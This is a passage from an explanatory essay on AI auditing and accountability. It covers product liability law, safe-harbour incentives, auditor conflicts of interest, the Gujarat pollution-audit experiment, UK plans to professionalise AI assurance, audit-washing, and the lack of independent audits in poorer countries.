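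A favourable audit doesn't settle whether an agency took reasonable care, even if everyone in the industry relies on the same kind of audit. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried radios for weather reports at the time, but the court found the owners at fault because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could decide that a careful agency would have tested more than its auditor did.

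Records made for other purposes can also count as evidence of knowledge. Beeler ordered Workday to hand over reports it had prepared on its own workforce under federal employment rules. Workday uses its AI tools for its own hiring, so the reports may show whether it knew of gaps between groups.

### The EU's new product liability rules

People injured by AI products in the European Union will soon have a stronger claim to compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, including AI, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for death, injury and some damage to property or data caused by a defect in their product, however careful they were. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the directive could help families with complaints like those in the American chatbot suits.

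An audit showing that the maker was careful is no defence under these rules, but assurance records can still determine the outcome of a case. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

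The maker can rebut each presumption, and good test records would help it do so. The records would also matter if the maker argued that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that most EU countries allow. A maker that never tested its product for an obvious danger will find it harder to defend itself against the claim.

The directive wouldn't help Owen much if he lived in the EU, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as a missing benefit or treat discrimination as damage in itself. If the refusal had caused diagnosed depression, he could try to sue the developer, but he would have to persuade a court that software for processing applications was unsafe. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI, including some about discrimination,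 but abandoned it in 2025.

### Can the auditor be liable?

Owen might also want to sue the auditor who tested only typed letters. The EU directive lists manufacturers, importers and certain sellers and service providers as possible defendants, but not auditors, so he would have to rely on national law.

English law would probably not help him, because he lost money and had no contract with the auditor. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords ruled that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who bought its shares after reading its accounts. Judges worried that one careless report could make an auditor liable to an unlimited number of people for unlimited sums.

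Courts are more willing to hold a certifier liable for physical injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal ruled that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. An auditor who approves a driverless taxi therefore probably runs a greater legal risk than one who approves benefits software. The risk also depends on the country, since French and German courts reached different results over the company that certified the PIP breast implants.

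The agency could sue the auditor for breach of contract, though such contracts often cap what the auditor has to pay. If auditors were liable to everyone a system harmed, they would be more careful, but insurance might become so expensive that only the largest firms could offer audits. It seems better to hold auditors liable only for tests they did badly and gaps they failed to disclose. If Owen's auditor had stated that the sample contained no handwritten letters, the agency would have used the software at its own risk.

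### Safe harbours: an incentive or a shield

A safe harbour is a rule that protects an organisation from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 includes a version of this, giving a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave. An early draft of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have gone further by giving developers of certified AI a defence against personal injury claims.

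The effect of such a rule depends on which audits qualify and how much liability it removes. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance each year of causing harm that would cost it £3 million in compensation and £2 million in fines. A superficial audit costs £30,000 and changes nothing. A thorough one costs £200,000 and halves the chance of harm, but claimants can use its report to help prove their cases, which adds £100,000 to the compensation the company can expect to pay. The table shows the company's expected yearly cost for each choice, including the audit.

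| Rule | No audit | Superficial audit | Thorough audit | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | £500,000 | £530,000 | £550,000 | No audit |
| Any audit removes all liability | £500,000 | £30,000 | £200,000 | Superficial |
| Any audit removes fines only | £500,000 | £330,000 | £450,000 | Superficial |
| Only a thorough audit removes fines | £500,000 | £530,000 | £450,000 | Thorough |

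The first row supports those who want a safe harbour. The thorough audit would halve the danger to the public, but the company avoids it because the report could be used in court. The second row supports its critics, because the company buys the superficial audit, the danger stays the same and injured people get nothing. Protection from fines alone still encourages superficial audits if any audit qualifies. In this example, only the last rule makes the thorough audit the cheapest choice, and it still lets injured people claim compensation.

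American environmental law has long had a rule roughly like this. The Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds its own violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The agency can still take back any profit the company made from breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that companies that had reported their own violations later had better compliance and environmental performance. Companies that volunteer may be more conscientious to begin with, so the policy may not be the only cause.

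The hard part for AI is deciding what counts as a thorough audit, since many systems still have no agreed test. A regulator could start by looking at what the organisation does after the audit. Owen's agency might escape a fine if it promptly reported the handwriting fault, fixed it and looked for everyone else the software had wrongly refused, but it would still owe them their benefits.

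## Who checks the auditors, and who pays them?

When a law rewards companies for passing an audit, they have an incentive to find a lenient auditor. Companies are usually free to look for one, because AI auditing still mostly lets them choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment on polluting factories in India, economists replaced this arrangement by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking their work. False reports fell by about 80%.

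### The conflict of interest

The argument against client-paid audits is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, can hire a different one next time, controls what the auditor sees, and often decides whether anyone else reads the report. An auditor who wants more work therefore has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues warn that the resulting bias can be unconscious.

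*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Companies that review themselves rank lowest. Auditors rank highest when someone other than the audited company appoints and pays them and they have an enforceable right of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall in between, because the auditor belongs to a separate organisation but the audited company pays it. The groups that test the most advanced models are a partial exception, since philanthropists also fund them.

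The threat of losing a client puts the most pressure on an auditor with few others. Rules in other fields typically treat a client as a risk to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose fees came equally from six AI developers would get about 17% from each. Defenders of client-paid audits can argue that approving bad products would ruin an auditor's reputation, which is plausible if the client needs to convince a sceptical buyer or insurer. But a company that only has to meet a legal requirement may prefer an auditor known for leniency.

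AI developers have leverage even over auditors they don't pay, because they control access to their models. They decide who may test an unreleased model, rarely give testers more than a few weeks, and set the terms in confidential contracts. A group that publishes a harsh report risks losing access to the next model. Other companies also hold back information. According to the UK government, they may do so because they worry about confidentiality, put commercial work first or don't realise that their systems are risky.

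Companies' control over publication varies. New York's hiring law requires employers to publish an audit summary, but contracts for testing advanced models often restrict what evaluators may disclose. In one compromise, METR, a non-profit evaluator, read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

The premises are mostly sound, but they only show that auditors have a motive. Someone has to repeat the auditors' measurements to find out whether they act on it.

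### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for false reports. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost about 40,000. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

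*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

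Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured emissions at a sample of factories under the old rules. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
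| All pollutants: readings that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The invented figures clustered just under the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have attracted more attention.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This suggests that the gain came from better incentives rather than better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Factories had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten in the year before the experiment.

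The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on one another. Without rechecks, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor, and auditors known for leniency would still attract clients if assignment were not random. The new rules also did nothing about factories that skipped the audit. About 30% of factories submitted no report in a given year, roughly the same share as under the old rules. New York has a similar problem with employers that publish no bias audit.

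### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. In AI, the best candidates for rechecking are audits that produce a number a second auditor can verify. For a hiring tool, the second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the same records. If a regulator rechecked a random fifth of all audits, an auditor who falsified one report would have an 80% chance of avoiding a recheck of it, but one who falsified ten would have only an 11% chance of avoiding a recheck of any of them. If a recheck cost as much as an audit, rechecking would add 20% to the total bill.

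Rechecking is harder when experts disagree about the test. Gujarat had legal limits and standard ways to measure emissions, whereas two careful auditors can honestly reach different conclusions about a chatbot. Paying auditors for agreement might only teach them to make the same mistakes. The software might also change between the audit and the recheck, so its owner would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested.

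Random assignment needs a large pool of competent auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations that evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI employ only a few hundred people full-time. These organisations also focus on different risks, so random assignment could send experts on biological weapons to test whether a model deceives its users.

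AI could do some of the checking, but that introduces another kind of dependence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to share its blind spots. Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds misses a fraction p of its own errors, and an AI auditor misses the same fraction. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

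p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If an auditor and a company's own software each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, 1% of the errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. An auditor who is financially independent of the company can still miss the same errors as its software.

### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government has decided to work on auditors' skills and ethics first. It estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in 2024, employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Third-party firms are a fairly small part of that market, and the government admits that the quality of their services is unclear. It still thinks the market could grow by about 30% a year, to over £18.8 billion by 2035, if the barriers to AI adoption come down.

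In its September 2025 roadmap, the government considered setting standards for individual professionals, certifying their methods or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the professionals. It judged the market too young for the other two options, partly because experts are still working out good methods and firms offer such varied services that common requirements would be hard to write. It also set up an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques.

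The consortium meant to build the profession launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, and is chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists three tasks for the consortium's first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information auditors need from clients. A certification scheme would come later, probably beginning with AI auditors. techUK, a trade association for companies that build, buy and use AI, leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so the companies that auditors will examine have a say in how the profession develops.

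Experience in Gujarat suggests that professional standards won't be enough. Auditors there had degrees and certificates, and could lose the certificates for cheating, yet they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. A code of ethics may help an auditor stand up to a client, but a voluntary code does little to stop an auditor who is willing to go along with the client.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports on 15 interviews with auditors, evaluators and other specialists, held between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees agreed that the work takes technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, which a single person is unlikely to have in depth. Nearly all saw some benefit in certification, but they disagreed on who should certify auditors, and many suggested their own organisation. Groves and colleagues point out that if experienced auditors don't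 bother to get a certificate, having one could become a sign of inexperience.

Most interviewees expected regulation and market demand to shape the profession. One wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027, because companies that expect an inspection every year prepare for it. Another feared that demanding rules would leave the market to the biggest consultancies, and thought this had largely happened with audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The sample is small, and many interviewees sell or certify audits, so they would benefit from a larger market.

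### Audit-washing and the proposed remedies

A company can mislead the public with an audit report that contains no false statement. Suppose a developer hires an auditor to examine its flagship chatbot, gets a good result and advertises itself as "independently audited". The audit didn't cover the cheaper model the developer sells to toy makers, or the web-search tool it added to the chatbot a week later. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when people mistake the part the auditor examined for the whole.

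Vague standards make audit-washing easier because buyers see the same certificate however much work a company did to meet them. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 by doing very little or an enormous amount.

To show how much an audit can support, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Length | What the auditor does | Feasible? |
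|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests several versions of one system and reads some internal documents | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff and reviews how it makes decisions | Expected during 2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Examines any part of the company, with full access to its models | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Looks for deliberate deception by the company | Not yet |

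They recommend Level 1 for all developers of the most advanced AI, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Audits at these levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that lies, as Volkswagen did about its emissions. Stating an audit's level would make it harder to present a three-week test as a verdict on the whole company. It wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, though, and a multi-year contract gives the auditor more money to lose.

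Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States set up that board under a 2002 law to decide who may audit listed companies, investigate auditors and fine them. A similar body for AI could recheck audits as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But the 2002 law left companies paying their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

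Several other parties could pay. Insurers have a financial interest in accurate findings, but mainly about harm that leads to claims, so they might not pay to find out whether software wrongly refuses people benefits. Business customers could share the cost, although each would prefer to let the others pay. A levy on the whole industry, with a regulator choosing the auditors, would come closest to the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse any one payment model, because there is so little evidence on how these models work, but they wanted to see progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

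Outsiders with a legal right of access don't need the company's money or permission. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a case from Buenos Aires, where the law allowed the city to use a face-recognition system only to look for listed fugitives. Two civil-society groups challenged the system, and in 2022 court-ordered technical examinations showed that officials had used it to run queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The case ended with a ruling that the system was unconstitutional. Lawsuits are too slow and expensive for routine checks, but a regulator could give approved researchers similar access.

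A public register of audits would make bad results harder to hide if companies had to register each audit when they hired the auditor. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason. If a company registered three audits and published one, journalists and customers would know to ask about the other two.

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI, to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. These developers will no longer be able to avoid bad findings by not having an audit. Making sure that auditors are independent will be harder. Rules against owning shares in the client or charging a fee that depends on the result help, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor on a fixed fee may still be thinking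 about next year's contract. Illinois could reduce the temptation to go easy on the client by having someone else repeat a random sample of the tests in each audit.

### Where nobody pays for audits

Much of the world has hardly any audit market to reform. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. Their strictest definition left ten to fifteen. They found no fully published audit from Sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

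Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for Eticas, which carries out audits and would benefit if funders paid for more of them. Their count may also have missed some reports, but even if the true number were three times as high, it would be tiny compared with the number of systems in use.

Some audits never became public. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a Latin American government's model that used data about 3.9 million children to identify those at risk. The developers had trained it to predict which children the authorities would separate from their families. They chose this outcome because the model could predict it best, although many children suffer serious harm without being separated.

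The model's high headline score, 0.94 out of 1, measured only how well it ranked children overall. Only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated. The model flagged roughly the top 5% of children, and these included 73% of those whom the authorities later separated. If these rates held for all 3.9 million children, the model would miss about 3,200 of some 11,700 separated children, and only about one in 23 flagged children would be separated. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, even though its training data included nobody of that age.

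Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it, so outsiders can't tell whether they corrected the model. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's 2021 audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the system's high-risk predictions for men were correct, compared with only 39% for women. Any hospital that uses the system can look up these figures and ask the supplier about them.

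Outside auditors who fund their own work may still be denied access to the systems they want to examine. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links people's records across government databases in the Indian state of Telangana, but was refused access. It published its method and its human rights findings instead.

Evaluators in poorer countries also depend on other people's computers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running any of the models, though this doesn't prove that it couldn't have. In the African projects, evaluators who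 designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or access to models had at most partial independence.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are scarce mainly for lack of money, and that auditors will appear once someone pays for them. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion, with less than half of one per cent for oversight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the development banks and foundations behind many of these systems to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, which they say no major funder does yet. A German development agency helped arrange thirteen voluntary assessments of projects it supported in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, most of them at an early stage. The teams shared their data and code, which suggests that developers may cooperate if a funder takes the lead. But funders have a conflict of interest too, since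 an unfavourable audit shows that they backed a bad system. A funder prompted the audit of the child-welfare model, and that report is still secret. The funding contract should therefore include a requirement to publish, agreed before anyone knows the result.
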